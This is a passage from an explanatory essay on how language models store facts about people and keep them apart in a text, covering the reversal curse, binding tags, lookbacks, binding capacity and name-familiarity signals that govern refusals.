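The way models train makes this unsurprising. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that B becomes likelier after A, and nothing in that step rewards the model for predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which one block of weights leads from A to B and another from B to A. Forward sentences fill one block and leave the other at zero, so for a reversed question

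score for the right name − score for any wrong name = 0

This is what Berglund and colleagues measured when the right name did no better than a random one.

### Could the record have a one-way index?

GPT-3 models of almost every size reversed the original sentence 100 percent of the time when it was in the prompt, so they can do the logic. Weaker models can fail even with the sentence in the prompt. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 preferred the wrong name when it had to reverse a father-and-son sentence this way. But for most models, the problem is how training stores a fact.

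A defender of the single-record view can reply that the model does keep one record per person but can look it up only by name, like an office that files its folders by name. *DiffER* (2026) describes MLP blocks as one-way memories, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse.

That explains only the top row of the table. In the bottom row, the model learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but when given his name, it failed to identify what he was known for. If training had stored the fact in a record under his name, the name should have retrieved it. The best remaining defence of the idea of one record per person is that Hawthorne was new to the model, which may have had no record of him to add to.

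*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that models did far better on reversed questions when they were trained on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. But a model that answers in both directions may just have stored the fact twice, rather than in a single record for the person.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, which raised accuracy on reversed questions about fictional celebrities from near zero to 45 percent in Gemma 3 4B and 86 percent in an older model, BERT. Accuracy fell to 0 if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asked for. In both models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a linear probe couldn't find a consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno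 and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the fact and its reverse as two entries. That is evidence against a single representation of the fact, though one person's record could still contain both entries.

Newer models show a smaller gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, about people and other things. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse in reverse.

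Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice result to mean that models associate the two parts of a fact in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Another explanation is that the model starts from each listed name and checks which one leads to the right fact, which requires only associations from names to facts. Reasoning may work similarly, by letting the model propose names and test them.

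### The curse as a binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the curse to two weaknesses in how models represent individuals. One is that a model uses its lower layers to represent a person it reads about and its upper layers to represent a person it is about to name. If training never links the two representations, what the model learns about someone in one role doesn't carry over to the other.

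To test this, they trained small models on invented facts, presenting many in both directions and withholding the reverse of others. When each entity had its own input vector instead of a name, standard models learned to reverse the facts, usually ranking the right answer at or near the top. When each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities, accuracy was 0.0 percent. So this kind of model can learn reversal if its input already identifies each entity.

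The other weakness is interference between similar names. Suppose the model is learning about two people at once, and α and β list how strongly each name activates the neurons in one MLP layer. Wang and Sun show that, in a simplified layer, one training step changes the first person's state a by

change in a = −η‖α‖² g₁ − η(α · β) g₂

Here η is the step size, and −g₁ and −g₂ are the directions in which training pushes the first and second person's states. If the names activate no neurons in common, α · β is zero and the second person's correction does not affect the first person's state. Suppose "Orla Venn" activates neurons 1 and 2, and "Orla Vane" activates neurons 2 and 3, all with strength 1. Then ‖α‖² is 2 and α · β is 1, so a correction for Vane moves Venn's state half as much as an equally large correction for Venn. If two people were both called Orla Venn, the two corrections would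 have equal weight unless context had already separated the people.

Wang and Sun got models to reverse facts about named entities by training them to predict the internal state of the answer instead of its tokens. Performance fell as more entities shared each name token, and in deeper models it dropped almost to zero when 20 entities shared each one. A special memory layer that gave each name nearly its own slot helped a great deal. But it relied on each name belonging to only one entity, so two people with the same name would share a slot.

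### How varied biographies attach facts to a name

A model can fail to answer even a question that starts from a person's name, if it has attached the fact to something other than the name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. The models learned to recite the biographies almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

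With one biography per person, the models answered 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different words and a different order, they answered 96.6 percent correctly.

A position probe reads the model's state at several points in a biography and tries to predict all six facts at each point, including those still to come. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer appeared, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who studied at this university works at Meta". When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe was nearly 100 percent accurate for every fact before the text had stated any of them.

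A query probe gives the model only the person's full name and predicts the facts from the resulting state. The probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the test questions, so the model could answer when it had linked the facts to the name itself.

Varying the order of the sentences matters because it leaves the name as the only cue that is always there. If the university always comes before the employer, the model can predict the employer from the earlier sentences without relying much on the name. The exception in the fixed biographies was birth date, which always came straight after the name, and the models correctly answered 33 percent of questions about it.

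Training on a single fixed biography per person therefore produces what the association view predicts. Training on varied biographies produces something closer to a record, with six facts available from one state. Similarly, simple formulas could recover both Bill Bradley's sport and his university from the same states in GPT-J. But six separate links from one name would give the same probe results. The experiment also gave everybody a unique name, so it can't show whether the model links the facts to a person or to a string of text.

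Training on text about some people can improve a model's recall of others who have little written about them. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and left everyone else with one. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their own text hadn't changed. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to associate facts with names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the added text probably needs to resemble the biographies it helps with.

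### From the average person to individuals

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models as they learned similar biographies. They compared each model with an ideal baseline that uses only how common each answer is, with no information about the individual. The baseline's average loss equals the entropy of the answers, which is H(Z) in the information test. With 256 equally common universities, for example, that loss would be 8 bits.

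The models matched this guesser very early in training and then stopped improving for a long time. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. The models began to learn who had studied where only after the plateau ended. So for part of its training, a model can write a plausible biography of anyone without representing any specific person.

During the plateau, the models were learning to attend to the name when predicting a fact. The researchers confirmed that this was the bottleneck by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which may partly explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrities were so useful.

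When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new individuals, its performance on those it had already learned about collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. Attention patterns hardly changed, so the team thinks the new facts overwrote old ones in the MLP blocks. If a model has a record for each person, the records share storage, and adding one can corrupt others.

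### Reaching a person without naming them

To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom the question doesn't mention, and then recall who his mother is. It should be able to do this if the description leads to the same record as his name, but not if it has only links from the words "Stevie Wonder". Edits to a model's weights often fail to change its answers to such questions. Researchers make the model answer immediately, because if it reasons in writing, it can write out "Stevie Wonder" and then use the name.

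A correct answer can still come from a shortcut, such as a training document that mentions both the song and the mother. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). Another solution is to test models on invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts they had learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This favours a mixed view, in which new facts connect more easily to facts the model has already learned well.

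Recent models do much better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked, for instance, on which day of the month the Best Actress winner for a film released in 1966 was born. The model has to identify Elizabeth Taylor without seeing her name. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions, Claude Opus 4 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 percent. Gemini 3 Pro also correctly answered 34 percent of the three-step questions. Always guessing a common answer would score below 5 percent.

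Many of the questions pass through US states or chemical elements instead of people, so these figures don't measure only recall through people. Greenblatt also couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning completely and notes a small chance that some of it went undetected. Even so, the improvement is hard to explain if models have only links from names. Greenblatt left out descriptions as familiar as "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

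Failures on such questions are harder to interpret. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of Allen-Zhu's series, every model answered one-step questions about birth years correctly at least 99.1 percent of the time. When the answer depended on a second person whom the question didn't ask about, most models did little better than guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50 percent accuracy, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

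The model may identify the right person too late to use the result. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the unmentioned entity was readable from a trained model's fifth layer before the second step began. Facts about a named person build up over the early and middle layers, so a model that identifies the person only in a middle layer may already have passed some of the layers that would look up those facts.

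### Why the answer may differ from person to person

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the obscure ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the encoded obscure ones. For lesser-known subjects, the model can often produce a fact in its original passage but not in answer to a question, like Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one biography per person.

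This suggests that a model may have something like a record for Barack Obama and only scattered links for Orla Venn. Thousands of writers have written about Obama, starting sometimes with his name and sometimes with his office, his books or his wife. Training on all that text teaches a model to predict facts about him from his name and his name from those facts, and his name is often the only thing the passages share. Venn may appear only in reports of the Roake trial, where "Roake", "fraud" and "convicted" predict the next word as well as her name does.

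Repetition alone wouldn't change that. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on the same biography of each person 1,350 times, and it still answered most questions about people outside the fine-tuning set incorrectly. Five differently written profiles of Venn would probably help a model associate facts with her name more than a hundred newspaper reprints of one report on the trial.

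## Keeping apart the people mentioned in a text

A model can answer questions about people who never appeared in its training data if the prompt describes them. Suppose a user pastes in this report: "Orla Venn covered the trial. The jury convicted Daniel Roake." The model has to connect the conviction with Roake and the reporting with Venn. This is called binding, and it requires more than detecting which names and events appear, because "Daniel Roake covered the trial. The jury convicted Orla Venn" contains the same names and events. A model that gets the binding wrong can accuse a reporter of the crime she wrote about, as chatbots have done to real people.

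### Tags that mark a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that placed, say, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to its state for each person and each attribute. For the kth pair in the text,

state at the person's name = f(person) + b(k)

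state at the attribute = g(attribute) + c(k)

f and g give the content (who the person is and what the attribute is), and b(k) and c(k) are the tags. The two tags in a pair can be different vectors, as long as later layers treat them as a match. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

A tag is hard to observe directly because each state mixes it with content. The researchers therefore took the state at the second name minus the state at the first and averaged this difference over 500 samples with varied names. The contents average out, which leaves

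d = b(2) − b(1)

They could then exchange the tags of two people without touching the content. In our example, they would add d to Venn's state and subtract it from Roake's:

f(Venn) + b(1) + d = f(Venn) + b(2)

f(Roake) + b(2) − d = f(Roake) + b(1)

Venn's state now has the tag that matches the conviction. The table shows the account's predictions for Venn next to the accuracy that Feng and Steinhardt measured in the capitals test with LLaMA 30B. They scored answers against the original text, so a successful exchange should bring accuracy close to zero.

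| Tags exchanged | Tags on Venn, Roake | Tags on "covered", "convicted" | Predicted answer about Venn | Measured accuracy, first and second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | covered the trial | 99%, 100% |
| The people's | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | convicted | 0%, 1% |
| The attributes' | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | convicted | 0%, 3% |
| Both | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | covered the trial | 97%, 99% |

The last row is the most convincing, because an intervention that merely damaged the model would do more harm when applied twice. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

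Tags from one kind of text often work in another. On the capitals task, the task's own tags gave 88 percent accuracy, and tags estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 percent. Tags from a task called Bios, whose attributes are several tokens long, gave only 47 percent. With three people in a text, a random guess is right a third of the time. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but a model solved one question-answering task in a different way.

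Tags can also be too similar for a model to tell apart reliably. When the researchers moved two pairs' tags close together, accuracy fell towards 50 percent, which is what guessing between two people would give. So a model could confuse Venn with Roake even if it represented both names and both events perfectly.

### Reading out who did what

If tags show which attribute belongs to whom, researchers should be able to read facts about people straight from a model's activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool for this and tested it on Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2. Each text described two people by name, country, occupation and favourite food. A propositional probe works in three steps:

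1. Simple probes go through the tokens and pick out names, countries, occupations and foods.
2. For each attribute, the tool measures how well its tag matches the tag on each name.
3. It assigns the attribute to the best match and outputs a fact, such as "Greg works as a nurse".

The second step requires finding which directions in the activations carry tags. The team erased the difference between two people's tags by moving both to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess. They then calculated which small changes to a name and an attribute would together restore the right answers. Fifty directions out of 5,120 were enough. With 50 random directions instead, the probe never got a whole text right.

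There were six facts per text, and the team compared the probe's list with the true one:

Jaccard index = facts on both lists / facts on either list

A probe whose only binding error was to swap the two people's occupations would share four facts with the truth out of eight in total, and so score 0.5. On simple templates like those in its training data, the probe averaged 0.99 and got all six facts right in 97 percent of texts. On short stories, it averaged 0.90 and got all six right 55 percent of the time. On Spanish translations of the stories, the figures were 0.78 and 26 percent. When asked directly about the stories, the model did better than the probe, getting all six facts right 93 percent of the time.

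The probe was more useful when something led the model to answer wrongly. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's own answers about the templates were completely right in only 7 percent of texts, while the probe was completely right in 98 percent. A false sentence about Venn therefore doesn't prove that the model bound the conviction to her, since the error can arise later. In a test with stereotyped occupations, the probe was also biased, but less so than the model's answers. Expectations about what kind of person does a job seem to affect both the binding and the answer.

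Feng and colleagues also report that different mentions of one person within a text share a tag. This is evidence that the model treats those mentions as the same person, though only within a single text. With three people, their measure no longer clearly distinguished the second person from the third, so it isn't yet reliable enough for a news article with a dozen names.

### What the tags encode

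Later experiments suggest that a tag mostly records order. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama 3 70B stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. They asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. Over the model's 80 layers, they traced the following steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the states at each character and object hold an ordering ID, such as "first character" or "second object".
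2. By layers 33 to 38, copies of these IDs are also at the drink, next to the drink's own ordering ID.
3. By layer 34, the final token of the prompt has the IDs of the character and object in the question. Attention matches them with the copies at the right drink and brings back that drink's ordering ID.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the drink's ID to fetch the drink itself.

The researchers call this pattern a lookback. The copy at the question is the pointer, the matching copy earlier in the text is the address, and the information that attention retrieves is the payload.

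Suppose the right answer in the first story is coffee, the second drink. In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the state at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. The model answered tea when they copied it after layer 56, but between layers 34 and 52 it answered beer, which is wrong for both stories. The state copied from those layers must have encoded something like "the first drink", which is beer in the coffee story.

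In an earlier experiment, Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information of two people's states so that each appeared to be in the other's place, and the answers hardly changed. That result is compatible with the finding above if the model fixes an order number while reading and later searches for that number without counting again.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that the order follows facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second fact. When a question asked about someone in Carol's position, the state at the end of the prompt was closer to the usual state for the second fact than to the one for the third. This happened in at least 96 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

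The same addresses work across texts. Zhou measured how the model's state changes when a question moves from one fact to another, averaged this change over many lists, and added it to the state for a question about a new list of four facts. Qwen then answered with the fact at the intended position 84 percent of the time, although the question still named somebody else. Gemma did so 54 percent of the time and Llama 36 percent, so order explains their answers less completely. Adding random changes instead almost never produced the intended answer.

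### Longer lists

Order works less well with many people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 groups and distinguished three ways to find an answer. Suppose the original text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the state at the final token from the second text into the first. The answer now depends on what that state contains:

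| Mechanism | What the copied state contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the place in the list: second | jam |
| Lexical | the name in the question: Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the answer itself: pie | pie |

If the copied state had no effect, the answer would still be tea.

The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring places in the list. The model compensated with the other two mechanisms. It mainly used the lexical one when the answer came last in its group. When the answer came first, it mainly used the reflexive one, because attention covers only the current and earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by retrieving a name already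 linked with tea.

The team combined the three mechanisms in one formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, the place the positional mechanism selects, and its width σ is greater in the middle of the list. The brackets equal 1 for the group the lexical or reflexive mechanism selects and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that used only position scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

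Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but they ran all ten tasks on only two of the models and two tasks on the rest. When they put 10,000 tokens of meaningless filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Everyone in these lists had a different name. If an article mentions two women called Orla Venn, the name doesn't distinguish them, so a model would have to depend more on position or on details such as their jobs. Telling them apart is probably hardest in the middle of a long article, where position is least reliable.

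### How training produces tags

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when symbolic mechanisms develop. In their binding task, the network reads two pairs and then one of the names again, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and must answer "tall". The actual inputs were arbitrary tokens in fresh pairings, so the network could not succeed by memorising which attribute goes with which name. The researchers then exchanged the tags and recorded the flip rate, how often the answer changed to the other attribute.

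The flip rate was 23 percent with a vocabulary of only five tokens and close to 100 percent with larger vocabularies. It fell to 44 percent when each token served only as a name or only as an attribute during training and the test reversed those roles. A network with no attention also reached 100 percent, so variety in the data seems to matter more than the network's design.

A network can also get the right answers without tags or anything like them. In Li and Webb's main task, a network sees an example such as "dog cat cat" and must continue a new sequence in the same pattern. When each token always had the same role, networks were almost perfectly accurate on familiar data, but the flip rate was near zero. Networks with a small vocabulary failed once the researchers reversed the roles. Some low-variety networks developed the more abstract mechanism, but only long after they learned to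 answer correctly.

Real language is varied and also biased, since "Orla" is nearly always a name and "convicted" never is. These small networks can't show how the two influences combine in a large model. Zhou's measurements on OLMo 2 7B give some idea. After 5 billion tokens of training, the model's state at the end of a question depended on which person the question named. By 42 billion tokens, it depended on the order of the facts, although the model still answered only half of the questions correctly. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) also suggests that training data matters. Its text-only models relied mainly on position, which tends to fail in texts longer than those in training, while models also trained on images matched content instead.

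### A tag is not a record of a person

A tag separates people within one text and lasts only while the model processes that text. Feng and Steinhardt note that this kind of binding has to happen in the activations, because only the prompt pairs Alice with France. The weights hold the general procedure for making and matching tags, but no information about Alice.

The tag for first place goes to Venn in an article that mentions her first, and to Roake in one that begins with him. The tag therefore helps the model keep people distinct within a text, and the exchange experiments show that the model uses it. But it fails the sameness test because it doesn't stay with the same person across texts, so it isn't evidence for the single-record view. It isn't evidence against that view either, since a model could have a permanent record of Barack Obama and still give him a temporary tag.

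Even within one text, the model may not keep an organised record of each person. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested this kind of tracking with two things of different colours. In the model's state at each thing's own token, that thing's colours were only slightly easier to read than the other's, and the advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The model apparently uses the original words again when a question requires them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) likewise found that the final token's state in Llama 3.1 70B does not consistently contain the current contents of all the boxes in a text.

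A model can still use new information. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small set of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that carries updated bindings forward and uses them when the model answers a question about the entity. If a court overturns Roake's conviction in a later paragraph, the model needs a mechanism like this to avoid repeating the old verdict.

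### When the weights already know the name

The model learned little about Venn's name in training, but it learned many facts about famous names. Feng and Steinhardt's formula suggests how those facts could coexist with facts from the text. Suppose a text says that Barack Obama ordered the soup and Daniel Roake ordered the fish. Exchanging their tags should make the model answer that Obama ordered the fish. It should not change the answer about Obama's wife, because the model retrieves that fact from its weights using the content part of the state. This experiment would show whether facts learned in training stay with the name when the tag moves.

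The available studies measure models' answers rather than tags. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compared how much a text could change a model's answers about real and invented entities. In Pythia 6.9B, answers about real entities were significantly harder to change for 73 of 122 open questions. The difference generally grew with model size, presumably because larger models have learned more about real entities.

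Models may still follow the text most of the time when it contradicts a stored fact that is harder to change. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a single text contradicted a model's stored answer, four of five models followed the text at least 94 percent of the time, even when they were most certain of that answer. In Wang and Song's tests, models likewise added a celebrity's details only where the text left a gap. When an article is about a famous person's namesake, the risk of confusing the two may therefore be greater for details the article omits than for details that contradict what the model has stored.

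### Binding across retrieved documents

A chatbot that searches for sources before answering may put several articles about the same trial into one prompt. The model then has to bind many people to many roles at once, and it can handle only a limited number.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured that limit by giving open models a list of names with a task for each, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. They defined the limit as the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. For a model that is nearly perfect with one pair, that means getting about half the answers right. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the limit ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most that the test allowed. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained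 with newer methods.

Size helped, but not always. In a finer test on models with up to 3 billion parameters, the limit grew roughly as

pairs ∝ (number of parameters)^0.82

so doubling the size raised it by about 77 percent. But the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million parameters to 12 billion. All of these models are small by current standards, so the numbers say little about how many people a leading chatbot can keep apart.

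Retrieved articles are easier than these lists in that they repeat the important names, which gives the model several chances to bind each person correctly. But they also introduce people in different orders, describe them differently, and sometimes concern different people with the same name, all of which makes binding harder. The *AmbigDocs* experiments on people who share a name are closer to retrieval than the lists are, although they recorded only the answers. The list experiments suggest that errors will often involve people mentioned next to each other, such as the reporter in a court report's byline and the defendant in its first sentence. One way to check is to rearrange the articles and ask again. If the model then says that somebody else was convicted, it has probably made a binding error, because rearranging the prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

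## Recognising a name and knowing the person

A model needs some internal sign of what it has and hasn't learned if it is to decline reliably when it has learned nothing about Orla Venn. Three things are easy to confuse here. A name can be familiar, meaning that the model processes it differently from names that appeared rarely or never in its training data. The model can hold facts about the person with that name. It can also report correctly whether it holds those facts. Experiments show that a name can be familiar to a model that holds no facts about the person, and that a model can hold facts about a person with a familiar name without correctly reporting that it does.

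### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a recognition signal, internal activity that marks a name as known or unknown. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

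They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the model's state at the last token of each name into features, and gave each feature a score:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

To find features that mark unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types, to favour features that worked for all of them. A feature that scored 0.9 for players but 0.1 for songs would rank below one that scored 0.6 for all four.

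The features that best separate known names from unknown ones are in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" feature responds to Michael Jordan, LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The team found similar features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In ordinary web text, the activity of these features had a correlation of at most 0.07 with the probability of the token. This suggests that they don't simply mark unlikely tokens, such as the hard-to-predict end of a rare name. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" feature was active for only 53 to 76 percent, depending on the model, and the "known" feature was wrongly active for 6 to 22 percent.

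### Turning the signal up

To test whether the model uses the signal, the researchers added a feature's direction d to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

new h = h + αd

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B was asked 100 questions about unknown names of each type. It declined some of them without any intervention. With the "unknown" feature added, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

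The "known" feature had less effect. Adding it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom the model otherwise declined to discuss. Across all the questions, though, the feature reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't reduce them at all.

These interventions were very strong, because the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. At one strength within the range the team used, the model also wrongly described Leo Barnhorst, one of the basketball players it didn't know, as a professional soccer player.

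The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in the later layers carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to a known name, and adding the "known" feature increased their attention to an unknown one. So a model could fail to produce a fact because these heads didn't collect it, even if it was available at the name. In Gemma 2 9B, the top "unknown" feature had little effect on attention, but the second-best one did affect it.

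The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before its developers trained it to chat, yet their features changed how often the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training connected refusals to a signal the model already had.

### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an invented person called Michael Batkin. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. This is a reasonable guess for a program that predicts text, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

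1. The format of a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. Those general features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball".

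Their interventions mostly supported this account. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most effects required activations far above their normal level. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

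The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

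An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the "can't answer" features start at 5, a familiar name subtracts from them, and the model answers if the result is below zero. Jordan's name subtracts 9, Karpathy's subtracts 6 and Batson's subtracts nothing. The model then answers about Jordan and Karpathy but not Batson, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether it can recall a paper by Karpathy. In the real model, several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

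### One signal for every known name

The recognition signal can't represent a particular person, because it is the same for everyone the model recognises. Ferrando and colleagues chose their features because they responded to players, films, cities and songs. The signal therefore fails the distinctness test, though it passes the use test.

In the Batkin experiment, the "known answer" features were active for Jordan, but activating them for Batkin didn't make the model say basketball. It chose a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. By contrast, activating the entity cell for a particular person or thing in Qwen2.5-7B often led the model to recall facts about that entity. So the recognition signal affects whether the model answers, and other activity has to determine whom the answer is about.

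This also means the signal is not evidence for the single-record view. A model that fits the association view could have the same signal if something in it responded to names with many strong links.

People who share a famous name are at particular risk. If a user asks about a plumber called Michael Jordan, the name alone could stop the model from refusing to answer, even though it has learned nothing about the plumber. None of these studies tested namesakes, but one of Wang and Song's findings is consistent with this possibility. GPT-5.6 Luna filled gaps in a text with a celebrity's details only if it had separately reported recognising the name. However, the three models in that study recognised 93 to 99 percent of the celebrities, so there were few unrecognised names for comparison.

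### Familiar names and false answers

Later work has confirmed that familiarity is easy to read from a model's activations, but has also found models that hardly use it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each type. Instead of looking for a feature, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of a layer's MLP neurons was. If a is one neuron's activation,

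p = a² / (sum of a² over all neurons)

concentration = sum of p² over all neurons

The concentration is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25 when four neurons are equally active, and 1 when only one is active. At the best layer, this measure or a closely related one separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on one type of name also worked well on the other types, as we'd expect if the signal is general.

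The signal indicates whether a person is famous much better than whether they exist. For athletes, the measures separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but obscure real names from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.82. The spelling of the invented names may account for part of even that smaller difference. In models like these, the signal for a real but little-known reporter such as Venn would be much like the signal for an invented person.

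Familiarity also did not guarantee correct answers. Brzezinka asked each model five times who each famous athlete was. From smallest to largest, the four models gave five correct answers for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. More lenient marking raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements. Yet even the smallest model's activations separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. Across all the names, two-thirds of which were obscure or invented, the models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 attempts.

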